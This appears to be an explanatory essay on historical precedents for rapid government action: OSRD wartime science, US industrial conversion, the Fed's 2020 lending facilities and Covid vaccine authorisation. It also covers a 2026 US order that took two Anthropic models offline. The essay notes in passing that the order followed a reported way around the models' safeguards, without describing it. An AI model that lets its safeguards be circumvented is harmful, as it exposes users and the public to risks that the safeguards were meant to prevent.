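# Precedents for rapid institutional adaptation under time pressure

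## What fast institutional action means and how to measure it

Rapid institutional adaptation happens when a government, central bank or regulator takes on new tasks, rules or forms of organisation in weeks or months instead of the usual years. The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known recent case. Developing a vaccine takes ten years on average and had never taken less than four, according to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took eleven months, from January 2020, when scientists shared the genome of the new coronavirus, to December, when US regulators authorised it for emergency use.

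Discussions of fast government action repeatedly cite the same few episodes. The United States organised its scientists for war from 1940 and then converted its car plants to weapons production. Central banks made emergency loans in 2008 and again in 2020. Operation Warp Speed, a US programme, paid for Covid-19 vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and regulators separately used emergency procedures to let people have them. The most recent episode, smaller and more unusual than the others, came in June 2026, when a US government order took two AI models offline on the day it arrived.

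That order is one reason people now ask the question about AI. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026). Three days later the government told the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said it would have to disable both models for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime", and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no tool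 except private, one-off directives. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. Because legislatures are slow to create such processes while companies release models quickly, it is appealing to look for institutions that were both quick and orderly and ask how they managed it.

### What counts as adaptation

An institution here means an organisation with a public job, together with the rules and routines that bind it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug laws it applies are one example. An institution adapts when its job, its rules or the organisation itself changes. If its staff do their usual work over weekends, it has sped up, which is useful, but it has not adapted.

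Institutions can speed up ordinary work and use different rules at the same time, as happened with the COVID-19 vaccines. Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* attributes the time saved to cutting the months developers normally spend waiting for results and approvals, not to dropping safety tests. On that account, much of 2020 was ordinary work with less waiting. But the FDA also allowed the vaccines to be used under an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits the use of an unapproved product during a declared emergency and follows a different rule from full approval.

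The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shows the difference between repetition and adaptation more clearly. In March 2020 it restarted three lending programmes from the 2008 crisis, which was mostly repetition. Fed officials said staff could do this quickly because they already knew the programmes, according to *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The Fed adapted that same month by committing to buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before.

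Time pressure exists when delay, even to gather better information, does damage that later action cannot undo. For example, a sound company that cannot refinance a bond due this week will default, even if help arrives next month.

### Four clocks

Economists divide policy delay into stages. Milton Friedman, who doubted that governments could intervene in time to steer the economy, distinguished three lags: before anyone recognises the need for action, before anyone acts, and before the action has effects. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes the passage. Textbooks often combine these into two. In Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, the "inside lag" runs from the shock to the policy response, and the "outside lag" runs from the response to its effect on the economy.

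It helps to divide a government's response to a crisis into four stages. Recognition lasts from the event until the people who can act accept that they have a problem. This can take months even with good statistics. Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* notes that economists may need several months to see a downturn in the data and a few more to be sure it is a recession. Decision lasts until someone with authority commits to a course. Implementation lasts until the measure takes effect, so that money moves, a factory runs or an order binds. The fourth stage lasts until the outcome changes. Friedman's scheme treats the decision and its implementation as a single point called "action", but a long time can pass between them.

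The Fed's corporate bond programme shows how large the gap between announcement and action can be. Between 20 February and 21 March 2020, the extra yield over US Treasury debt that investors demanded on BBB-rated bonds, the lowest tier of investment grade, rose by 3.7 percentage points. On 23 March the Fed announced two facilities, one to buy bonds already on the market and one to buy new bonds directly from companies. It had no system in place for either. *The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities* (Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Fed hired an outside investment manager, set up a legal entity on 13 April, and bought its first shares in bond funds on 12 May, 50 days after the announcement. It bought its first individual bonds on 16 June, day 85. The facility for new bonds opened on 29 June, day 98, and no company ever used it.

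The announcement began to affect bond prices seven weeks before any buying took place. In the week after the announcement, the extra yield fell by about 1.5 percentage points on BBB bonds and 1.1 points on better-rated ones, a drop among the sharpest 1 per cent of weekly changes. On the day buying began, the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin* (2020) already described a dramatic improvement since March.

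The announcement probably accounts for only part of the fall in yields. Yields stopped falling between 9 April and 12 May and fell further once purchases started, and Boyarchenko and colleagues report that dealers without a bank behind them returned to the riskier bonds only then. The Fed had also announced several other measures around 23 March, and the CARES Act, a relief law worth over $2 trillion, followed within days, so it is hard to attribute all of the first week's fall to one programme. An announcement also won't have this effect in every crisis. A promise to buy bonds can calm a bond market because much of the problem is fear of finding no buyer, but a promise of a vaccine does not make anyone immune.

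The same programmes look slow when measured in dollars. On 18 June, more than eleven weeks after the CARES Act became law, the Congressional Oversight Commission (2020) found that most of the lending facilities set up with the Act's money were not yet operating. Together they had bought $6.7 billion of assets, out of the nearly $2 trillion that the Fed said they could support. According to GAO's audit, the total had reached about $24 billion by mid-November, a little over 1 per cent of capacity. Fed officials replied that they had designed the facilities as a backstop, which should be used little when private credit is flowing. That answer is fair for bonds but less convincing for small firms and local governments, which were still struggling to borrow or balance their budgets at the end of 2020. It is also not obvious when to stop measuring, since three of the facilities still held about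 $672 million in loans in January 2026, according to GAO.

### The six cases side by side

The table gives one defensible set of dates for each case. "First result" means the earliest visible change in the world, however small.

| Case | Start | First decision | First result | Usual duration, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime science | September 1939: war in Europe | June 1940: National Defense Research Committee | No single date; dozens of projects | None; no earlier operation of this scale |
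| Industry conversion | December 1941: attack on Pearl Harbor | January 1942: War Production Board | February 1942: car makers stop civilian production | No agreed figure |
| Central-bank lending (2020) | Early March 2020: bond markets seize up | 17 March 2020: first emergency facilities | By 30 March 2020: corporate bond yields fall | About 5 years to write the rule for the same lending power |
| Operation Warp Speed | 12 January 2020: virus sequence shared | May 2020: programme launched | December 2020: first doses | About 10 years for a vaccine |
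| Vaccine authorisation | 20 November 2020: Pfizer applies to the FDA | 11 December 2020: FDA grants an EUA | December 2020: first doses | 12 months for FDA review |
| AI model order | 9 June 2026: models launch | 12 June 2026: order arrives | 12 June 2026: Anthropic disables both models | None; no earlier order of this breadth |

The last column is the weak one because only the vaccine rows have a measured baseline. In *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*, Lythgoe and Middleton (2021) report a median review of 21 days for the Covid vaccines, against 12 months for the 21 vaccines that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, but this compares emergency permission with full approval. The central-bank figure is a rough substitute for a baseline. In 2010 Congress told the Fed to write a rule for Section 13(3), the clause of the Federal Reserve Act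 that allows lending beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and the Fed finished in December 2015. That shows how fast the same institution worked on the same subject without a crisis, though drafting a rule is a different job from making a loan. For wartime science, Gross and Sampat (2022) stress in *Crisis Innovation* that the organisers had no precedent and improvised much of the structure as they went, so "faster than usual" has no clear meaning there.

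Start dates are also a matter of choice. If we count from May 1940, when President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft a year, industrial conversion took about nineteen months longer than the table shows. In the AI row, the launch is only the earliest possible start, because the government acted on a reported way around the safeguards. The "result" in that row is when the models were switched off, which is not the same as when anyone became safer.

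The time measured for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine varies more than a hundredfold depending on the starting point. The FDA's review took 21 days. According to the data in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, the vaccine took eight months to go from the start of human trials to European authorisation. By comparison, the vaccines that the FDA approved in the previous decade averaged eight years in clinical development, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Speed, Evidence, and Safety Characteristics of Vaccine Approvals*. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took eleven months from the sharing of the virus's sequence, which *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* dates to 12 January, and 10.0 years from the first key patent, as Beall, Kesselheim and Hollis (2022) calculated in *Premarket Development Times for Innovative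 Vaccines*.

Measured from the patent, the Covid vaccine seems to have been developed quickly, but not extraordinarily so. Beall and colleagues found a median of 15.3 years for six earlier vaccines, with times falling steadily since the 1980s. The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is tiny and the researchers had to trace the Covid patents through published articles, as regulators had not yet listed them. Even so, the eleven months came at the end of about ten years of work on the technology.

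Comparisons between institutions can go wrong in the same way. Health Canada took a median of 84 days to review the Covid vaccines, four times as long as the FDA. But Lythgoe and Middleton note that companies had applied in Canada an average of 65 days earlier than in the United States. Canada authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 9 December, two days before the United States did.

### The trouble with famous successes

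The way these cases were selected is a deeper problem that better dates do not fix. People remember fast action mostly when it succeeded. Political scientists call the resulting error "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they share the outcome one wants to explain.

Scholars of economic growth had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments controlled labour tightly, and concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The pattern disappeared in the wider set, where repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth and more repression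 went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries, which the earlier studies had left out, had repressed labour just as often. Geddes concluded only that the five successes could not support the theory, and accepted that a fuller test with other factors might revive it.

Accounts of crisis government are open to the same mistake, because writers tend to credit the same few conditions for fast responses. One is an acute shock, a sudden, visible event that most decision-makers accept as an emergency. Another is an agreed objective, a goal that the main parties share and can check they have met. A third is pre-positioned capacity, meaning research, staff, factories, contracts or plans that exist before the crisis. All three are plausible explanations, but their presence in the fast responses explains little if the slow and failed ones had them too.

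The pandemic gives some reason to doubt that a shock explains fast action. Gross and Sampat call the vaccine programme the most successful part of the Covid response, but add that the pandemic posed dozens of other problems that might have benefited from a coordinated research effort. All of these problems arose in the same country and the same emergency, so a shock cannot be enough by itself. Gross and Sampat make a similar point about the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, which many people invoked as a model in 2020. It was one of many research programmes running at the same time, and people remember the most spectacular one.

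*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that the bias should worry case-study authors even when they explain a single case and make no general claims. To say that a condition mattered in Warp Speed, for example, a writer needs some idea of what would have happened without it.

Even a single success proves that fast action is possible, which matters when someone says it cannot happen. A sample of successes can also explain differences among its own members, as Geddes allows. For example, the Fed's thirteen facilities of 2020 shared a pandemic, a central bank and a legal power, yet the gap between announcement and opening ranged from 3 to 98 days. The three that the Fed revived first from 2008 took 3, 5 and 28 days, while most of the new ones took between 47 and 98. That fits the officials' remark about familiarity, but two facilities were exceptions.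 One for asset-backed securities, also revived from 2008, took 86 days, and a new one that funded small-business lenders took 7.

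## How the United States organised wartime science, 1940 to 1945

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. By the middle of 1946 one new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), had spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). Its contractors improved radar, built rockets, tested malaria drugs and did the early work on the atomic bomb. The agency grew out of a one-page proposal that Vannevar Bush took to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. Bush was an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation.

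### From a one-page proposal to an agency

Roosevelt agreed to Bush's plan in about ten minutes, according to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 8* (2015), but Bush had spent much longer preparing it. Bush also chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had directed government research on flight since 1915, had Army and Navy members, and could pay universities for studies. He wanted a similar body for every other kind of weapon. He had discussed this with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968; first published in 1946), OSRD's official history, reports that NACA's secretary drafted a bill for Bush in May 1940. Bush then cleared the plan with the armed forces and with Roosevelt's closest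 adviser, Harry Hopkins, before seeing the president, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The National Academy of Sciences, which might have seemed the obvious body to organise wartime research, gave advice only when a government department asked. Under a ruling by the government's chief auditor, it also had to find its own working funds to run research for federal agencies. According to the Academy's *The Academy in World War II*, it had no such funds, and changing the arrangement would have taken an act of Congress. But Roosevelt could create Bush's committee by executive action and pay for it from money already at his disposal.

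Roosevelt signed the letters of appointment on 15 June. By 20 June the Army had sent lists of its research projects, and on 27 June the president approved the order creating the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman. The committee held its first regular meeting on 2 July. On 29 August, eleven weeks after Bush's ten minutes with Roosevelt, it approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, which agreed to start before anyone had drawn up the paperwork.

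All this happened well over a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The fall of France had alarmed Bush and Roosevelt, but Gross and Sampat describe the European war as little more than a newspaper headline to most Americans in 1940. A few well-placed people who accepted that there was an emergency were enough to found a committee. The organisation's budget was only $6.2 million in 1940–41, but it rose to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43.

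NDRC's first year also exposed gaps in its remit. It could pay for research but was not meant to turn the results into finished equipment. It also did no medical work, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle in nearly every earlier war. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt created OSRD by executive order, citing the national emergency he had declared a month before. OSRD took in NDRC, added a Committee on Medical Research, and got its money from Congress.

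### How a project moved through the agency

Most weapons projects began in one of NDRC's specialist sections, where civilian scientists met officers who knew the problem from the field. OSRD staff, the armed services and Allied governments could all suggest ideas. The section wrote a short plan with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. NDRC voted on the plan at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. He could also approve urgent requests immediately. His first test was whether the work would help win this war, which is one reason he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets. In medicine, laboratories submitted their own proposals. More than thirty committees of outside specialists graded these by letter, an early large-scale use of peer review.

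To find researchers, Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities in the summer of 1940 asking what staff and facilities they had, and Conant followed up with fifty of the best equipped. By early August the answers filled a catalogue that people at NDRC called "the Bible". The committee turned to universities first because it expected industry to be busy making weapons. It favoured places that needed the fewest new people and buildings, and put cost and fair distribution second. According to Baxter, the supply of scientists limited the work, but money never did. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's projects had already involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists.

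The government had no standard contract for research, so NDRC invented one. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a set date, and the contract left the method open. It ran for a short period, often six months, on the informal understanding that NDRC would extend it if the work went well. Reviewers could deal with a project within a week, and contractors nearly always started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The agency's small size also helped. Baxter notes that Bush or his executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, could immediately settle a question that might take a large department two weeks.

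OSRD also had to give employers a reason to take on the work. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that it paid overhead, the indirect costs of running a laboratory, at 50 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for firms. Patents caused more trouble. NDRC's first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several firms refused to sign. They were lending their best staff at cost, often to work on problems close to their own business, and could be denied rights to an invention while a competitor received a licence.

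After long negotiations, NDRC offered a second clause, the "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a permanent free licence for military use. NDRC had wanted the licence to cover all government uses but failed to get that. It kept the original "short form" for laboratories that the government had largely equipped, as at MIT, and for medicine, where researchers disapproved of patents.

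When nobody knew which method would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. It also stayed involved after the research was done. One office looked for manufacturers who could make enough units for a field test, whether that meant one radar set or thousands of rockets. Military testers sometimes misused the new devices or drew the wrong conclusions from a trial, so OSRD began sending scientists into the field too.

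### Radar

Radar detects ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. Scientists understood the principle before the war, but equipment for microwaves, the short radio waves that suit compact sets, was too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British technical mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought blueprints and prototypes to the United States, including the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves. The magnetron gave NDRC's existing microwave committee the component it had lacked.

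MIT's new Radiation Laboratory began work on 10 November 1940 with about twenty scientists, several months before NDRC and MIT finished the contract. By January they were testing sets on the roof, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. But Baxter notes that the armed services had received no microwave sets by the time of Pearl Harbor, thirteen months after the laboratory opened. Funding nearly lapsed in July 1941, when Congress was late with its appropriations, and MIT's trustees and John D. Rockefeller Jr. each promised up to half a million dollars to cover the salaries of key staff.

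The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people. NDRC rejected a suggestion to divide it among several universities, because the parts of a radar system depend on one another and a split would have made coordination and secrecy harder. NDRC did move the work on jamming enemy radar to Harvard. The staff mostly improved one radar set after another rather than developing competing designs in parallel.

Production was harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed they could hand a working model to a manufacturer, but very few companies had made anything similar. Eventually, firms sent engineers to the laboratory to study the device and draw up plans, and set up production lines only after testing prototypes. By 1945 the armed services had bought over $3 billion of radar, about nineteen times the value of OSRD's radar contracts.

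### Penicillin

The main problem with penicillin was quantity. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and ten years later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford purified the active substance. They could not make enough to test it properly, and British drug companies were too stretched by the war to help. Florey went to the United States in 1941, where A.N. Richards, the pharmacologist who chaired the Committee on Medical Research, promised to do what he could to speed up production.

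The committee backed two routes. Chemists at nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to work out the structure of penicillin and synthesise it. A government laboratory and four reluctant drug companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, tried to get more of it from the mould. The companies paid for this second effort themselves. OSRD's job was to remove obstacles. It showed the companies evidence that the drug worked, passed technical information between them, and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate legally. It also helped them get equipment through the War Production Board, which ran the conversion of industry to war work. The companies gave up part of their output for trials, free at first, and a committee distributed the drug to hospitals in return for detailed case reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients.

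Treating one patient took about a million units of penicillin. According to Gross and Sampat, firms made 40 million units a month in 1942, enough for about forty patients. They made 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for roughly 650,000 patients. Gross and Sampat write that supply met military and civilian demand by 1943, but this does not fit their figure of 425 million units for December of that year, enough for about 425 patients. Mass supply seems to have come in 1944, three years after Florey's visit.

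OSRD was responsible for only part of this success. Its penicillin contracts came to less than $3 million, mostly for clinical testing, and the War Production Board recruited the twenty firms that took part in the scale-up. The attempt to make penicillin synthetically failed during the war. It may have slowed production by fermentation, since companies had less reason to build a fermentation plant if chemists might soon make it obsolete. The chemists' findings did help to produce new kinds of penicillin in the 1950s.

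### Malaria and the atomic bomb

Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all the US supply of quinine, the standard malaria drug. OSRD spread the search for a substitute across many universities and firms, and a central survey tracked the compounds so that teams did not repeat one another's work. Firms could submit compounds in confidence, and many never signed a formal contract. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people.

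The search for new malaria drugs produced chloroquine, which became important after the war but came too late for use during it. The troops took atabrine, a German drug that had been on sale before the war. Soldiers disliked its side effects, and their generals hesitated to force it on them. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. Here the useful result came from testing an existing drug and from military discipline.

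Work on the bomb started slowly. Roosevelt had set up a small committee on uranium in 1939, which became part of NDRC in 1940, but NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether the research had any military value. Bush did not get a clear instruction to proceed until October 1941. By May 1942 OSRD was backing five rival ways of making the explosive material, and the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before proving any of them. This was an early form of at-risk production, making a product in quantity before it is known to work. OSRD soon dropped two of the methods, and on 1 May 1943 it transferred the research to the Army's Manhattan Project.

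The table compares the four programmes using Gross and Sampat's figures. The largest contractor's share roughly indicates how far OSRD concentrated each programme.

| Programme | OSRD contracts | Largest contractor | Approach | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 183, worth $157 million | MIT, 65% | One main laboratory, steady improvement | Electrical firms |
| Atomic fission | About 100, worth $14–19 million | University of California, 30% | Five rival methods | The Army and its contractors |
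| Penicillin | 54, worth $2.8 million | Massachusetts Memorial Hospital, 67% | Two rival routes | Drug firms |
| Malaria | 78, worth $4.8 million | University of Chicago, 16% | Wide search by many teams | Makers of an existing drug |

### What the speed cost

OSRD concentrated its spending in a few places. Ten universities received 61.5 per cent of its research spending, and MIT alone received 23.1 per cent. Massachusetts, California and New York received about 74 per cent of the money for weapons research. Much of this concentration resulted from the decision to build large central laboratories.

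Personal connections also played a part. NDRC recruited largely from its members' own networks, and the three universities that received the most funding each had a representative among its founding members: Compton of MIT, the physicist Richard Tolman of Caltech, and Conant of Harvard. Compton was in charge of the division that covered radar when the radar laboratory went to MIT. The largest industrial contractor, Western Electric, was the manufacturing arm of the Bell System, whose laboratories Jewett ran. These connections don't prove favouritism, since MIT also had scientists with microwave experience and was close to both an airport and the sea for tests. NDRC's leaders expected criticism for concentrating its funding and decided that results mattered more. A peacetime agency would have had a much harder time defending the same choices.

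Relations with the armed services were uneven too. The Naval Research Laboratory saw NDRC as a competitor, and Bush got his way only by winning over other Navy offices. The Army's Ordnance Department showed little interest in help with tanks. Liaison officers changed jobs so often that scientists had to keep finding new contacts. In 1942 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made Bush head of a committee on new weapons, but Baxter reports that the committee never made contact with the officers who planned operations.

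The work also harmed some people directly. The medical programme tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions in ways that would be illegal now. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter, 2016) reports that OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths connected with its work by the end of May 1943. Five scientists died in June 1942 when two Navy blimps collided during a test of underwater flares. Because universities paid their salaries, the federal compensation law did not cover them, and Roosevelt did not sign a special act for four of the families until March 1944. Contracting out had let OSRD expand without hiring thousands of civil servants, but it also left some people doing dangerous work without the compensation cover that civil servants had.

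### OSRD and the Manhattan Project as models

Supporters of the Moon landings, cancer research and climate research also held up the Manhattan Project as a model, long before Covid-19. Gross and Sampat think OSRD is sometimes the better model. The Manhattan Project had a single technical goal and one customer, and the armed forces could use the bomb without changing much else about how they fought. OSRD worked on dozens of problems for many different users, and its results often depended on those users changing their habits. Radar, for example, was of little use without trained operators and new tactics.

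On this view, the pandemic was more like OSRD's task because it posed many problems besides vaccines. In a 2023 essay, Gross and Sampat argue that US researchers crowded into some questions and neglected others because nobody was assigning work or sorting good evidence from bad. No agency today has the role OSRD had before it closed in 1947. Gross and Sampat suggest either an agency that the government could activate in a crisis or emergency funding rules within existing agencies.

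The gaps they describe were real, but it is less clear that a central agency would have filled them. Gross and Sampat are careful about how far the OSRD model extends. Nearly all of OSRD's users were in the military, which could order people to adopt a new device. Much of the response to Covid-19 or climate change depends on private firms and individuals in a divided political environment, and climate research needs far more international coordination than OSRD managed. OSRD could also draw on dozens of capable universities, whereas the United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of firms that do research, so a catalogue and a few personal networks would cover much less of the research system.

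The evidence is also biased, because much of what historians know about OSRD's methods comes from Bush, Stewart, Conant and Baxter, who all had reasons to present the agency favourably. Bush himself was wary of copying OSRD. In his 1968 foreword to Baxter's book, he called it an error to assume that an organisation that had worked once would work again under new conditions.

Germany and Japan offer a partial comparison, since they fought the same war and also had good scientists. In Baxter's account, Germany expected to win quickly, so it stopped basic research on radar in 1940 and drafted thousands of scientists. Japan set up a Board of Technology in early 1942, modelled on OSRD. The board's head reported to the prime minister, but the Army and Navy answered only to the Emperor, and the board could not coordinate their research. The two services' systems for identifying friendly aircraft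 used different frequencies, so neither service could tell the other's planes from American ones.

The Japanese board suggests that OSRD's structure would have achieved little without the cooperation Bush had secured from the armed services, although this account of the board comes from an American official history written in 1946, which is not a neutral source on the losing side. A single central agency was not strictly necessary either. Britain divided its war research among many separate groups, and British scientists supplied both the magnetron and the purified penicillin that the American programmes built on.

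## How US civilian industry converted to war production, 1940 to 1943

In 1940 the United States had almost no arms industry, but its factories made most of the world's cars. Over the next few years, these factories and thousands of others switched to making weapons. Munitions output, valued at constant prices, rose from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $8.5 billion in 1941, $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, according to government figures reprinted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

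War production grew fastest after Pearl Harbor, but much of the groundwork for 1942 dates from the eighteen months before the United States entered the war. A weapons plant could take a year or more to build, equip and staff, so the conversion was less sudden than the growth after the attack suggests.

### Weak agencies and reluctant manufacturers

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. American firms had built about 3,100 in 1937, most of them small private planes. Roosevelt also used a 1916 law to revive the National Defense Advisory Commission without asking Congress. The commission had seven civilian members and no chairman, and it could not give orders. Gropman notes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that nobody told the commission which kinds of aircraft the president wanted.

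In January 1941 Roosevelt set up a second body, the Office of Production Management, under William Knudsen, who had run General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader. It had little power over civilian production either. In August he added a third, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. Its executive director, Donald Nelson of the retailer Sears, worked under Knudsen at the Office of Production Management but also passed the board's instructions down to him.

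Manufacturers had good reasons to hesitate. A weapons plant would be worthless if the war stayed in Europe, and steel companies had run at only a fifth of capacity a few years earlier, as Fogel, Fogel and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy*. Customers also had money for cars again. When Leon Henderson, who oversaw prices and civilian supply, ordered a cut in car production in July 1941, the industrialists at the Office of Production Management disputed his right to do so. Roosevelt settled the dispute by giving the industrialists that authority. They and Nelson's board agreed on cuts in August, but these did not take effect until 30 November, a week before Pearl Harbor.

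Foreign governments were in more of a hurry than the United States. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered over 6,000 American planes and put about $72 million into American aircraft factories. Pratt & Whitney, an engine maker that had been nearly bankrupt in 1938, doubled its Connecticut floor space with French money. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941, which let the United States supply its allies without immediate payment, provided another $7 billion. These orders built factory capacity that the United States could later use, although Britain and France had only been trying to get planes for themselves.

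### Who carried the financial risk

The government persuaded companies to build weapons plants mainly by taking on the risk itself. Its most powerful tool was the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories and machine tools and leased them to the firms that ran them. Its parent was the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era emergency lender whose powers Congress had widened in June 1940 so that it could finance defence plants. Alcoa, then the only American aluminium producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that it built quickly once it could get profitable, low-risk contracts, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. By the end of the war the federal government owned about 90 per cent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity.

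Firms that used their own money to build a new defence plant could deduct the cost from their taxable profits over five years instead of twenty. On a $10 million plant, this raised the yearly deduction from $500,000 to $2 million, so the firm could recover much more of its outlay before the orders stopped. The Senate Finance Committee passed the measure by 11 votes to 10 in July 1940, which suggests there was little agreement at that point.

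Most aircraft contracts paid cost plus a fixed fee. The government reimbursed the firm's audited costs and added a fee agreed in advance. The legal limit on the fee was 7 per cent, but the Army Air Forces usually paid 4. On a bomber expected to cost $250,000, a 4 per cent fee came to $10,000, whether the actual cost was $200,000 or $300,000. A company could therefore take on a product it had never made without risking ruin, but it had little reason to economise. Fred Searls, who sat on the government's main planning committee for war production, blamed these contracts for much of the waste of labour, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). Nelson saved more time in March 1942 by telling officials to negotiate contracts instead of inviting competing bids.

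### The last car

Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January 1942 and put Donald Nelson in sole charge. Nelson could allocate materials, make any company accept war orders and requisition property. One of his first orders ended civilian car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February.

The car industry employed more than 500,000 people and used 80 per cent of the country's rubber. By Gropman's figures, it made over half of all American aircraft engines and 80 per cent of tanks and tank parts during the war. Smaller firms made more unusual changes. International Silver, which had made tableware, ended the war making surgical instruments, automatic rifles and, at its peak, three million petrol bombs a month.

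Converting to war production usually required new machines. When Ford began to make Pratt & Whitney engines, its existing tools suited only about a tenth of the work. The engineers, the suppliers, and the habit of planning production in large volumes did carry over.

Stopping civilian production completely seems to have worked better than reducing it gradually. In July 1942 the Planning Committee's staff reported that the plants that converted most effectively had given up civilian work altogether. Most other industries had received uniform percentage cuts, which were quick to draft but left each firm still using managers and materials for a small amount of civilian production.

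In March and April 1942, Nelson gave up a large part of his power by agreeing that the Army and Navy could place contracts without the Board's prior approval. Critics have called this his great mistake. Gropman thinks he may have had no realistic choice, since the services had always bought their own weapons and would have fought to keep doing so. The Board also lacked staff who could check so many contracts, even though it grew from 6,000 employees to 18,000 in six months. But his decision meant the Board had to divide materials among contracts whose number it did not control.

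### Why priority ratings stopped working

At first officials managed shortages with priority ratings. They gave each contract a rating, the highest being A-1, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Congress revived this method in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

Ratings ranked orders without regard to how much material was available. If a mill had 100 tons of steel plate and A-1 orders for 150 tons, the ratings put all of those orders ahead of refrigerators but gave the mill no way to choose among them. A-1 orders soon routinely exceeded supply, because an official who gave a contract a lower rating could be blamed if it ran late. Contractors could also pass ratings on to their subcontractors, and they passed on the highest one. Landon-Lane and Rockoff write that an A-1 rating had become little more than a "hunting license" for materials. The government divided A-1 into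 ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and when too many orders reached the top of that scale, it added AA and then AAA.

The forecasts behind the orders were also poor. The Army and Navy Munitions Board estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the actual requirement was nearly a million.

In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores, possibly hundreds, of production lines closed briefly because materials had not arrived, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime agencies. The War Production Board tried having manufacturers report their stocks and orders in detail so that it could decide what each could buy. But it had too few people to process the reports, and some of its own officials opposed the scheme.

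### The feasibility dispute

Better rationing could not help much if the total demand was impossible to meet. On 6 January 1942 Roosevelt had announced targets of 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks and 6 million tons of shipping for that year, and 125,000 planes, 75,000 tanks and 10 million tons for 1943. Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, its chief economist, set out to check whether the economy could meet these targets. Kuznets had led the work on the first official US national income accounts in the 1930s, and Nathan had been his student.

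They compared the programme with everything the country could produce. At the Planning Committee's first meeting, on 20 February 1942, Nathan estimated that national income would be $105–110 billion that year, of which munitions and war construction could take about $40 billion. For 1943, he estimated $60 billion out of $125 billion. The schedules for 1942 already totalled $47 billion. Nelson knew this but decided to aim for the $47 billion.

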